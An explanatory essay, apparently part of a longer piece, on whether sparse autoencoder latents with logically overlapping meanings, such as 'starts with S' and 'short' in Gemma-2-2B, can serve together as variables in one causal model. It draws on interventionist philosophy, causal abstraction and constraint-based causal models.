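# Logical overlap between sparse autoencoder features used as causal variables

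## Sparse autoencoder latents and what makes a causal variable

Sparse autoencoders are small neural networks that break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can name. The parts often overlap in meaning. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, names the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder they found a part that responds to words beginning with S and another that responds to variants of the word "short" ("short", "SHORT"). Every "short" is also a word beginning with S. Suppose Gemma reads "short" and correctly answers "S". Someone explaining the answer might list both "starts with S" and "short" as causes and draw an arrow from each to the answer. Whether one causal model of how the network spells can include both as causes depends on what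 such a model requires of its variables and on what kind of thing an autoencoder supplies.

### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation model describes a system by a set of variables and a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use a forest fire as their example. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, otherwise 0. F is 1 if the forest burns. If either source of flame is enough, the equation for the fire is

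F = max(L, M)

and if it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, M). Factors outside the model determine L and M, and the modeller takes the oxygen and the dry wood for granted. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, from right to left only: a fire that starts in some other way does not make lightning strike. The function on the right must also give an output for every combination of its inputs. Here there are four, and the equation covers all of them whether or not they ever occur.

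An intervention sets a variable's value from outside the model. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose lightning has struck (L = 1) and the arsonist has dropped the match (M = 1). If either is enough to start the fire, setting M to 0 doesn't prevent it, because the lightning still starts it; both L and M must be set to 0. If the fire requires both, setting M to 0 is enough to prevent it. This procedure assumes that each equation represents a separate mechanism that can be disrupted without affecting the others. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work gave the framework its present form, makes this assumption explicit.

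Setting a variable is different from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure lowers the reading and also brings a storm, so a low reading predicts a storm. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, without looking at the weather first, the chance of a storm doesn't change. In Pearl's notation, P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm), but P(storm | reading = low) does not.

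Interventionist theories of causation start from this contrast. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The philosopher James Woodward adds conditions to make sure that the intervention is clean:

- The intervention alone determines X, overriding X's usual causes.
- It does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial fails here if the act of taking a pill makes patients feel better.
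- Nothing that affects Y by another route has brought the intervention about.
- Other causes of Y keep their values, except those that lie on the path through X.

Whether changing X changes Y can depend on which other variables are held fixed. Suppose X acts on Y directly with strength a, and also through an intermediate variable Z, so that Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ. The total effect of X on Y is then a + bc. If a happens to equal −bc, the two routes cancel and no intervention on X alone will change Y, even though X influences Y by both routes. If Z is held fixed, changing X does change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore separates total causes from direct ones. X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable in the model at some value. The match is a direct cause of the fire by this test, because varying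 M changes whether there is a fire when L is held at 0 in the forest where either flame is enough, and when L is held at 1 in the forest that needs both. Because the test uses a separate intervention for each variable, it depends on what philosophers call independent fixability, which means that the variables can take any combination of their possible values.

Causal graphs are drawings of these relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y relative to the variables in the model. Adding an intermediate variable can make a direct cause indirect. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the modeller's choice of variables is subjective, but once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct. The candidate variables for forest fires come from ordinary life, but those for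 a language model have to come from somewhere else, and sparse autoencoders are one popular source.

### From activations to latents

At each layer, a language model represents a token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector of numbers, its activation. Single coordinates of that vector seldom have a single meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, the subject of a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*: networks represent more features than they have dimensions. In the simplest version the activation is a sum,

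h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where each feature has a value f and a direction w, and the number of features d is larger than the number of dimensions m. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Some directions must therefore lie partly along others, and reading off one feature picks up interference from the rest.

This is tolerable as long as the features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Two features can even share one number, with one represented by positive values and the other by negative values. Sparse features are rarely present together, so a decoder that cuts off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

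How much two features' directions overlap need not match how much their meanings overlap. Chanin and colleagues show this in a toy simulation of four features with perpendicular directions, in which one feature occurs only when another does.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as two equations, for an activation x:

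f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder, in the upper line, multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds a learned offset and applies σ, a function that removes negative values. The result f(x) is a list with one entry for each hidden unit, or latent. Latent i is active on x when its entry f_i(x) is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation. Each latent has its own decoder direction W_i, a column of the matrix W_dec, and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of these directions plus the offset:

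x̂ = Σ f_i(x) W_i + b_dec

Training minimises a loss with two main terms,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The function S penalises latent activity, for instance by summing the activations, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty. A higher λ gives fewer active latents per input and a worse reconstruction. Some designs instead allow a fixed number of latents to be active and switch off the rest.

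Researchers call the full set of latents a dictionary. A dictionary normally has many more latents than the activation vector has dimensions, because features outnumber dimensions. Leask and colleagues worked with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 dimensions. The smallest had 768 latents and the largest had 98,304, or 128 per dimension.

Neither term of the loss rewards a latent for matching a human concept or for being logically independent of other latents. Researchers hope that training for sparse reconstruction will still produce latents that match real features, and *C²R* (2026) describes the ideal outcome as a one-to-one mapping between latents and features.

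Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways, and using it for both sides of the mapping makes it hard to discuss whether the mapping holds. *Position* (2025) defines an autoencoder feature as the activation of a single latent neuron. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for a concept that the model actually operates on and "latent" for a learned direction that may encode it. From here on, "latent" means one hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder, with its activation and decoder direction. "Feature" means a human-interpretable property that the network represents, which a latent may or may not track.

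In the Gemma example, latent 6510 in one of the dictionaries behaves like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) People labelled the latent "starts with S" because of this behaviour, and the label fits well but not exactly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as sets of data points and compares the sets that people define with the sets that a model induces. Searching for the neuron that learned a given concept can produce different neuron-concept pairs from searching for the concept that best describes a given neuron.

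### Parent and child features

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy in which one feature is the parent of another, the child, if the parent is present whenever the child is. Two features can be present or absent in four combinations, and the hierarchy rules out the one where the child is present without the parent. For example, suppose the parent is "starts with S" and the child is "is the word 'short'". The word "short" has both features, "sand" has only the parent, and "table" has neither, but no word has only the child.

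The gap for "short" comes from spelling, because the word is no longer "short" without its initial S. This is definitional dependence, where logic or meaning, rather than a causal process, makes one value limit another. The definition of parent and child also admits pairs without this dependence. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) mentions a feature for French loan words that is active across French Wikipedia, including every time a grammatical feature for "as/like" is active. That looks like a regularity of the text, and different text might break it. Implication in the data is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for a relation that no intervention could break.

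Below, "parent" always refers to the more general feature. In writing on causal graphs, the word means a direct cause, which we call a "direct cause" here. Neither a parent feature nor its child directly causes the other.

In feature splitting, several specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one. For example, latents for geometry and topology may replace a latent for mathematics. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries the general latent's direction there. Latent 6510, for example, does not fire on "short".

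### Ablation and causal graphs of latents

Researchers mostly find latents by observing when they fire. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), practitioners rank latents by how closely their activations vary with some behaviour across natural prompts, then use the top-ranked ones to change that behaviour. The ranking doesn't measure how much a particular edit should change the output, and editing a top-ranked latent may have no effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore sets a higher bar for causal claims, requiring researchers to intervene on the latent and measure the change in the model.

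The commonest intervention is ablation, which sets a latent's activation to zero. A complication is that the autoencoder's copy is never exact, so feeding x̂ back into the network would itself alter the output. Chanin and colleagues add the reconstruction error back in, which leaves the network's behaviour untouched until they ablate something. Ablating latent i then turns the activation x into

x − f_i(x) W_i,

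and the rest of the network runs on from there. Only that latent's contribution has gone. In the language of structural equations, the encoder's equation for latent i has given way to f_i = 0. Some researchers substitute the latent's average activation for zero, or transplant its value from another prompt. Steering works in the other direction, by adding a multiple of the decoder direction.

In the spelling experiments, the prompt lists a few words with their first letters and ends with a word whose first letter the model must supply. The experiments measure the logit (the model's raw score before conversion to a probability) of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. If ablating a latent at the word's position sharply lowers this difference, the latent was helping the model spell the word.

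A null result is harder to interpret. Ablating a latent that is already at zero on an input changes nothing, so the test shows no effect there even if the latent affects the output on other inputs. The result also depends on the layer. Chanin and colleagues explain that beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, ablations at the word's position have little effect because the model has already copied the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt.

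Researchers can combine many such measurements into a causal graph of latents. Its nodes are latents, often from several layers, and the output the researcher wants to explain. An arrow means that changing one latent changes a later latent or the output. It marks a direct cause in the interventionist sense only if the effect remains when the other nodes are held fixed. The interventions all act on latents, which are numbers inside the network, but people read the graph through its labels, which name features. Someone who sees one node labeled "starts with S" and another labeled "short" might ask what would happen if the word were "short" and did not start with S.

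People disagree about whether two latents can be variables in the same causal model when the feature of one is the parent of the other's. One view is that they cannot, because no intervention could make the child present and the parent absent, and that combination has to make sense in any model that contains both. Another is that the model can keep both variables if it includes a constraint, a non-causal rule that excludes the impossible combination. Others reply that the latents are separate quantities in the network's computation, that each can be set on its own, and that only their labels overlap.

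## The view that overlapping features cannot share one causal model

The case against putting "starts with S" and "short" in one causal model begins with an old problem in the philosophy of causation. David Lewis explained causation through counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Roughly, one event causes another if the other would not have happened without it. This definition counts too many things as causes. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying "hello" did not cause her to say it loudly. Halpern and Hitchcock, who give this example, report that Lewis added the condition that cause and effect must be distinct events, with no logical relation between them.

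Halpern and Hitchcock impose the same condition on the variables of a causal model. Let H₁ be 1 if Martha says "hello" and 0 otherwise, and let H₂ be 1 if she says it loudly and 0 otherwise. A model with both variables lets the modeller set H₁ to 0 and H₂ to 1, so that Martha says "hello" loudly without saying "hello". Halpern and Hitchcock call this intervention meaningless. They argue that the condition has a clear rationale in causal modelling, where models are meant to answer questions about interventions, even though it can look ad hoc in Lewis's theory. They doubt that any careful modeller would choose variables with logically related values. "Starts with S" and "short" are related in the same way as H₁ and H₂.

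### Independent fixability

The test for a direct cause requires being able to fix the other variables separately. Weslake's *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) states a condition that a model must meet for this test to be available for every pair of its variables. For any proper subset of the variables (any selection that leaves out at least one), it must be metaphysically possible for independent interventions to produce every combination of values that those variables can have individually. Weslake calls this condition Independent Manipulability and describes Woodward's independent fixability as a related condition.

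"Metaphysically possible" is a weak requirement, met by anything that could coherently happen, even if nobody has the means to bring it about. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) mentions moving the moon to show that its position causes solar eclipses. Nobody can do this, but everyone understands what it would mean, so the moon's position is an acceptable variable. But a word cannot be "short" and not start with S, even in principle.

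Weslake's condition applies only to proper subsets of a model's variables, so H₁ and H₂ technically pass when they are the only variables in the model. Each proper subset then has at most one variable, and each variable can take both of its values alone. The pair fails once the model has a third variable, such as whether a neighbour wakes up, because H₁ and H₂ together are then a proper subset. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule excludes the pair even without a third variable. The difference hardly matters for causal graphs of latents, because such a graph always includes the output that the researcher wants to explain.

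Between 2012 and 2014 the philosophers Eronen, Yang and Hoffmann-Kolss each concluded that models are problematic if their variables violate independent fixability. Much of this debate is about whether a mental state can be a cause if a brain state already necessitates it. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments against mental causes rest on mistaken assumptions about what an experimenter should hold fixed. But even people who want overlapping variables in one model accept that the standard framework does not allow them. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, extend the framework because a standard model cannot contain total cholesterol alongside the kinds of cholesterol that add up to it.

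Baumgartner and Casini argued in 2017 that nobody can manipulate a part and its whole independently, as an ideal intervention requires. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a blog post on how the parts of a mechanism contribute to its behaviour, objects that scientists manipulate both all the time. They do, but that alone doesn't answer the argument, because an experimenter who changes a whole by changing one of its parts has made a single change. Showing that the two can have conflicting values would take a second, separate change.

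The requirement keeps two overlapping variables out of the same model, but either can still be a cause. Under Weslake's definitions, X is a cause of Y if at least one model represents it as one. One model of Gemma's spelling could contain "starts with S" and the answer, another could contain "short" and the answer, and both could be correct. But the researcher gives up a single model that shows how much each feature contributes when the other is held fixed.

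### What goes wrong in a model that breaks the requirement

One complaint is that some entries in the equations are meaningless. Suppose the modeller adds a variable for the neighbour, who wakes up if Martha is loud enough. The neighbour's equation must give an output for all four combinations of H₁ and H₂, including the one in which Martha greets someone loudly without greeting anyone. The modeller can write 0 or 1 for that combination and no experiment could show that either is wrong, even though the facts are supposed to determine the equations once the modeller has chosen the variables.

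A separate complaint is that interventions produce changes that look causal but are not. Replacing the word "short" with "table" removes both the feature "short" and the feature "starts with S", and the reverse replacement adds both. A researcher who drew an arrow wherever changing one variable changes another would therefore draw arrows in both directions. With a barometer, the same researcher would draw an arrow only from the weather to the needle, because moving the needle doesn't change the weather. According to Weslake, philosophers have known since Jaegwon Kim's work in 1973 that counterfactual theories fail if they admit events related by metaphysical necessity, and interventionists use Independent Manipulability to exclude such events.

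The third complaint concerns observation. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider the hours that a person spends in a day on work (W), exercise (E), sleep (S) and everything else (O). These satisfy

W + E + S + O = 24.

Someone who records the four numbers over several days will find that they are statistically dependent. Part of this dependence has no causal source, because it comes from the arithmetic fact that the numbers must add up to 24 hours. It is therefore an exception to a principle that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, which says that when two variables are dependent, either one influences the other or they have a common cause. Treating the person's decision as the common cause and drawing arrows from it to all four variables does not remove the problem, because that graph implies that someone could intervene on each variable separately. Setting all four to 7 hours, for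 example, would make a day of 28 hours.

The same constraint makes the effects of the variables hard to define. If a person works an extra hour, they lose an hour of exercise, sleep or something else, so no experiment can isolate what the extra work does to their health. It is also unclear which variable the experimenter has changed. Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask what would make a switch from work to exercise an intervention on exercise rather than work. The person's intention might settle it, but people don't always understand their own motives. Features related by meaning raise the same question. Changing "short" to "table" could count as an intervention on the word or on its first letter, and the change itself doesn't determine which.

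### Separate parts for separate variables

Research on neural networks has a formal counterpart to the requirement. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what a network does. The network is the low-level model, with variables such as the activations of individual neurons. The algorithm is the high-level model, and its variables stand for concepts that people understand. One way to connect the two is constructive causal abstraction, which works as follows:

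1. The researcher divides the low-level variables into cells that do not overlap. Each high-level variable gets one cell, which cannot be empty, and a further cell holds whatever the algorithm ignores.
2. For each high-level variable, a map converts settings of its cell into values of the variable. At least one setting of the cell must correspond to each value.
3. Intervening on whole cells in the network and then converting the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention in the algorithm.

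The first two steps imply that the variables can be fixed independently. Suppose "starts with S" gets neurons 1 to 10 and "short" gets neurons 11 to 20. Some setting of neurons 1 to 10 corresponds to "starts with S" being absent, and some setting of neurons 11 to 20 corresponds to "short" being present. No neuron is in both groups, so an experimenter can impose both settings at once. The same reasoning applies to any number of variables and any combination of their values.

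This is a problem for nested concepts, such as "the word is 'short'" and "the word starts with S". If the network uses the same neurons for both, the researcher can't give each concept its own cell, so the two cannot both be variables in the algorithm. If the network uses different neurons, the researcher can switch the first concept on and the second off, and the algorithm must predict what the network then does. But no word fits that combination, so at least one variable no longer means what its label says. Either way, a constructive abstraction cannot contain both concepts with their ordinary meanings.

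Overlap between neurons is much less of a problem than overlap between meanings. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher redescribe the network in new coordinates before dividing it into cells. In their example, a model rotates two binary inputs by 20 degrees and stores the result as two numbers, each of which depends on both inputs. Undoing the rotation gives each input its own number. But the redescription has to pair the states of the old model one-to-one with all combinations of the new variables' values. A parent and a child can't both be new variables, because no state would pair with a present child and an absent parent.

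Constructive abstraction requires disjoint cells, but Geiger and colleagues also define a more general relation, exact transformation, which doesn't divide the low-level variables into cells. The requirement that variables be separable therefore follows from one precise and natural definition of a faithful description, even though that definition doesn't refer to the meanings of words. Their theory doesn't prove that every useful description of a network must meet this requirement.

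### Three patterns of overlap

The share of a model that the requirement affects depends on how the features overlap. In the tables below, 1 means a feature is present and 0 means it is absent.

**A child implies its parent.** One of four combinations is missing.

| Starts with S | Is the word "short" | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | "short" |
| 1 | 0 | "sand" |
| 0 | 0 | "table" |
| 0 | 1 | missing |

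P stands for the parent, C for the child and A for the answer, which is 1 if the model answers "S". If the model always spells correctly, A = P fits every possible word. So does A = max(P, C), the equation for the forest that burns if there is lightning or a match. The two equations differ only in the missing row (P = 0, C = 1), where the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Only the second equation's graph has an arrow from "short" to the answer, and no choice of word could show which graph is right.

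The parent feature, "starts with S", passes the test for a direct cause because changing "sand" to "table" changes the answer while "short" is held at 0. The child feature, "short", can be tested only with "starts with S" held at 1, since it cannot vary when the parent is held at 0. In that test, changing "sand" to "short" makes no difference to the answer. A researcher could make it a rule to leave out any arrow that no experiment supports, but then a convention would determine the shape of the graph.

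Sometimes the child's values make sense only if the parent is present. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of Jones, who dies suddenly just before his 80th birthday. One variable is 1 if he dies then and 0 if he goes on living, and another is 1 if he was born and 0 if he was not. If he was never born, he neither dies nor goes on living, so the first variable has no value. They conclude that a model with this variable cannot show that his birth caused his death. Similarly, a feature that is 1 if a word starts with a capital S and 0 if it starts with a small s has no value for "table". Two of the four combinations of parent and child values are then missing, instead of one.

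**Child features jointly make up their parent.** Suppose, for simplicity, that mathematics consists of algebra and geometry, and that a text can be about both. The parent, mathematics, is then present exactly when algebra, geometry or both are present.

| Algebra | Geometry | Mathematics = 0 | Mathematics = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | allowed | missing |
| 1 | 0 | missing | allowed |
| 0 | 1 | missing | allowed |
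| 1 | 1 | missing | allowed |

Half of the eight combinations are missing. Fixing algebra and geometry at any values also fixes mathematics, so no experiment can show that mathematics is a direct cause of anything while both of its children are in the model. Algebra can still vary while mathematics is held at 1, but only if geometry is present to keep the text mathematical.

The problem is worse if the children add up to the parent, as the hours of work, exercise, sleep and other activities add up to a day. Any three of these four numbers determine the fourth, so none of them can change alone. Janzing and Garrido Mejia make a related point with a mechanical device of arms and hinges that has four degrees of freedom. Four suitably chosen positions and angles describe the device completely, and a fifth variable would only add a constraint. A parent that is a function of its children is a surplus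 variable in the same sense.

**Two features exclude each other.** A word can't begin with both S and T.

| Starts with S | Starts with T | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | "sand" |
| 0 | 1 | "table" |
| 0 | 0 | "grass" |
| 1 | 1 | missing |

With only these two letters in the model, each feature can vary while the other is held at 0. If the model has a feature for every letter of the alphabet, no feature can change while the other 25 are held fixed. An English word begins with exactly one of the 26 letters, so changing its first letter turns one feature off and another on. Only 26 of the 2²⁶ (about 67 million) combinations of feature values are possible.

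Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a railway case of this kind, in which an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track. A model might have one variable for whether the train takes the left track and another for whether it takes the right one, but the train can't be on both. They recommend replacing these with variables for whether each track is blocked, since either track can be blocked whether or not the other is. This remedy requires related quantities that can vary separately, which aren't always available. Spelling has no obvious equivalent of a blocked track, and a modeller might do better to replace the 26 variables with a single variable whose values are the letters.

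### Definition, fact and co-occurrence

A researcher can't tell from an empty row in a table of counts alone whether the requirement applies. The row may be empty because of what the words mean, how the world happens to be, or which texts are in the dataset.

Algebra is by definition a branch of mathematics, so a text can't be about algebra without being about mathematics, and no discovery, invention or work of fiction could change that. The requirement rules out such a pair of features in any model that also has an output to explain. It also rules out pairing "short" with "starts with S", or pairing features for two different first letters, which exclude each other.

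Paris is in Europe as a matter of geography, so a collection of accurate texts about the city would leave the row for "Paris, but not Europe" empty. The combination still makes sense, because the city could have been founded elsewhere, and a novelist can move it to another continent. If the feature represents only the word "Paris", texts about Paris, Texas, fill the row without any fiction. Janzing and Garrido Mejia distinguish constraints that hold by definition from those that result from a mechanism, which another mechanism could replace. Only constraints that hold by definition fall outside the usual causal framework, so the requirement permits a model with both "Paris" and "Europe".

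The line isn't always this clear, because Weslake's condition refers to metaphysical necessity, which may cover more than what is true by definition. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O, although this doesn't follow from the definition of "water" and chemists had to discover it. If they are right, the condition rules out putting "water" and "H₂O" in the same causal model, just as it rules out "algebra" and "mathematics". The same question arises if brain states necessitate mental states, which is the case Weslake discusses.

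Mere co-occurrence is the weakest reason to keep two features out of one causal model. For example, "as/like" and French loan words occur together in French Wikipedia, but a passage in another language could contain words for "as" or "like" without the loan words, so the pair meets the requirement. A graph based only on French Wikipedia would still have no data for the missing combination. Researchers could fill that gap by collecting or writing more text, which they could not do for the combination that "short" and "starts with S" leave out.

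## The view that definitional relations can be written into the model as constraints

A rule that keeps overlapping variables out of the same model can be inconvenient. Doctors usually report a patient's total cholesterol, but its components affect the arteries in different ways. Combining a study of the total with a study of the components requires a model that contains all of them. A researcher has the same problem after measuring how "mathematics" affects a language model's output in one experiment and how "algebra" affects it in another. One solution is to keep the overlapping variables and write the definitional relation between them into the model as a constraint. Experimenters then don't have to hold one variable fixed while changing another when the definition makes that impossible.

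### Woodward's amendment

Cholesterol is also the example that Woodward uses to argue for changing the rules about what to hold fixed. Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, sets out the argument before criticising it. High-density cholesterol (HDL) lowers the risk of heart disease, low-density cholesterol (LDL) raises it, and total cholesterol (TOT) is their sum:

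TOT = HDL + LDL

Under the original test, LDL is a direct cause of heart disease only if changing it changes the risk while HDL and TOT stay fixed. But fixing HDL and TOT also fixes LDL, so LDL fails the test. HDL and TOT fail for the same reason, so adding TOT, which contains no new information, would leave none of the three as a direct cause.

Woodward concludes that the test requires the wrong controls. If one variable cannot be changed without changing another, we learn nothing about what either causes by imagining changing one alone. He extends this reasoning to supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. Many philosophers believe that mental states supervene on brain states.

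Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, writes out the amended definitions, which Woodward states only in part. They make two exceptions to the original rules:

- An intervention on X may also change variables that are related to X by definition or supervenience, and it may affect Y through them.
- An experimenter who tests whether X is a direct cause of Y need not hold fixed any variable related to X or Y in this way.

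In a test of LDL, the experimenter still holds HDL fixed but lets TOT change along with LDL. This matches ordinary practice, since researchers who test a drug don't try to vary whether patients take it while keeping the chemicals those patients swallow the same.

Baumgartner shows that a simpler amendment, which ignores every variable left out of the model, goes too far. Suppose a device pushes a barometer's needle down whenever the air pressure falls. In a model that contains only the device, the needle and the storm, the device would count as a clean intervention and the needle as a cause of storms. Woodward's exceptions avoid this result because air pressure is related to the needle by causation, not by definition or supervenience.

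Weslake proposes a more conservative amendment, which requires an intervention on X to be clean in every model that contains the intervention, X and Y. Variables that necessitate X can never appear in those models, so they can't disqualify the intervention. A parent feature and its child can then both be causes, but still only in separate models.

Woodward's version changes the result for Gemma's spelling. Under the original test, the "short" feature was not a direct cause of the answer "S", because it made no difference while "starts with S" was held fixed. Under the amended test, an experimenter can replace the word "table" with "short", which changes both features and the answer. Both features now count as direct causes, so the graph has an arrow from each. But the two arrows don't represent separate contributions, since a single replacement establishes both.

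### Constraints and disconnection

Woodward's amendment tells experimenters what they may leave free, but it doesn't show how to calculate what happens to the free variables. Beckers and colleagues provide a way to do this. Their models have three parts:

1. The signature lists the variables and their possible values. It separates exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, from endogenous variables, whose values the model is meant to explain.
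2. The equations compute endogenous variables from other variables. A standard model needs one equation for each endogenous variable, but here some can go without.
3. The set of allowed states contains every combination of values that satisfies the constraints. A constraint can be an equation, such as the one for total cholesterol, or an inequality. If a child feature C implies its parent P, for example, the constraint is C ≤ P.

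An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant, as before. The solutions are the allowed states that satisfy the resulting equations. The claim that Y would equal 1 after the intervention is true if Y equals 1 in every solution. If there are no solutions, this claim and the claim that Y would equal 0 are both vacuously true, because there is no solution in which either fails.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with two researchers who study heatstroke, one in Celsius (T_C) and the other in Fahrenheit (T_F). A combined model has the constraint

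T_F = 1.8 T_C + 32.

An exogenous variable sets T_C to 35, so the constraint makes T_F 95. T_F has no equation of its own, and a patient has heatstroke if T_C is at least 40. If someone sets T_C to 40, T_F becomes 104 and the patient has heatstroke. Setting T_F to 104 should have the same effect, but the equation for T_C still gives 35, and the constraint rules out 35 °C with 104 °F. The model therefore has no solution, so the claim that the patient stays well is vacuously true.

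To fix this, Beckers and colleagues introduce an operation called disconnection, written disc(T_C). It removes the equation for T_C without replacing it with a constant, so only the constraint limits T_C. Setting T_F to 104 and disconnecting T_C gives a single solution, in which T_C is 40 and the patient has heatstroke.

The choice of which variables to disconnect can also specify how an intervention is carried out. Beckers and colleagues describe a point by its horizontal and vertical coordinates and also by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the origin, and an intervention sets its horizontal coordinate to 6. Disconnecting distance and angle moves the point sideways to (6, 4). Disconnecting distance and the vertical coordinate moves it outwards along the same line to (6, 8). Disconnecting angle and the vertical coordinate gives no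 solution, because the point would have to rotate around the origin, and no point at a distance of 5 has a horizontal coordinate of 6.

Constraints can also connect two levels of description. Beckers and colleagues suggest combining a detailed model with a simplified one and adding a constraint that matches their states. For a neural network, the detailed variables could be neurons and the simplified ones concepts. The concepts "starts with S" and "short" could then depend on the same neurons. Constructive causal abstraction doesn't allow this because it gives each concept its own group of neurons.

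### Ambiguous interventions on total cholesterol

Disconnection doesn't always lead to a single answer. The cholesterol model of Beckers and colleagues has a third component, very low-density cholesterol (VLDL), which contributes to harmful fats called triglycerides. The constraint is

TOT = HDL + LDL + VLDL.

Plaque in the arteries increases with LDL and triglycerides and decreases with HDL. Suppose a patient has 50 units of HDL, 120 of LDL and 30 of VLDL, for a total of 200, and someone sets the total to 180. If the modeller disconnects only LDL, it falls to 100 and plaque decreases. If they disconnect only HDL, it falls to 30 and plaque increases. If they disconnect all three, the levels can take any values that add up to 180, and the model doesn't determine whether plaque increases or decreases. Spirtes and Scheines introduced this example in 2004, and Beckers and colleagues follow them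 in calling this an ambiguous intervention.

The ambiguity can make a well-run trial misleading. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial that uses diet to keep one group's total cholesterol high and another's at a medium level. The medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Dong argues that this difference isn't the effect of total cholesterol, even if the trial has no confounding or random error, because a different diet could produce the same totals with different amounts of LDL and HDL. Holding HDL fixed would remove the ambiguity in Dong's two-component example, but the trial would then measure the effect of LDL.

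Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. Dong points out that total cholesterol could have a well-defined effect on some other aspect of health even though its effect on heart disease is ambiguous.

### Removing and adding a parent feature

None of these papers applies constraints to features, so the following example is our own. Suppose again that mathematics consists of algebra and geometry. C₁ is 1 if a text is about algebra, C₂ is 1 if it is about geometry, and P is 1 if it is about mathematics. The output Y is 1 if a language model continues the text with the word "polynomial", and we assume that this depends only on algebra. The text determines C₁ and C₂, and the rest of the model is

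P = max(C₁, C₂) (constraint)

Y = C₁ (equation).

P has no equation. The constraint and the equation for Y together leave four states:

| Algebra (C₁) | Geometry (C₂) | Mathematics (P) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the text is about algebra only. If the modeller sets P to 0 without disconnecting anything, the equations have no solution, because the equation for C₁ still gives 1. The modeller therefore disconnects both children. With P at 0, the only remaining state is the first row, where both children and Y are 0. Removing mathematics thus has a definite result, whatever the text was about before.

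Suppose the text is about cookery, and the modeller disconnects both children and sets P to 1. This leaves the other three rows. Y is 1 in two of them and 0 in the third, so the model doesn't determine the output. Adding mathematics is an ambiguous intervention for the same reason that changing total cholesterol is.

Removing a parent feature such as mathematics from a text is well defined because there is only one way to do it, which is to have every child absent. Adding the parent is ambiguous because different combinations of children would make it present. If n children can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways for the parent to be present, or 1,023 for ten children. If the children exclude each other, there are still n ways. For a total such as cholesterol, both raising and lowering it are usually ambiguous, since its components can add up to a given total in many ways.

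The modeller can make the addition definite by disconnecting only one child. For the cookery text, disconnecting only algebra gives the effect of adding algebra (C₁ = 1 and Y = 1), and disconnecting only geometry gives the effect of adding geometry (C₂ = 1, with Y still 0). But as with cholesterol, holding one component fixed turns an intervention on the whole into an intervention on the other component.

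One could also average over the three rows. If 50% of mathematical texts were about algebra only, 40% about geometry only and 10% about both, adding mathematics would produce "polynomial" 60% of the time. That figure depends on the collection of texts as well as on the language model, and would be lower for a collection with a larger share of geometry-only texts.

The ambiguity also disappears for some outputs. If Y were 1 whenever the text was about either subject, it would be 1 in all three rows, and adding mathematics would have a definite effect. Whether a parent feature can be added unambiguously therefore depends on whether its children differ in their effects on the particular output.

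### Does the parent have an effect of its own?

The equation for the output Y in this example contains only algebra, but Woodward's amended test also draws an arrow from mathematics to Y, because removing mathematics from an algebra text changes Y from 1 to 0. Geometry gets no arrow, because changing it while algebra stays fixed does not change Y. Someone could object that the arrow from mathematics is superfluous, since algebra alone determines Y.

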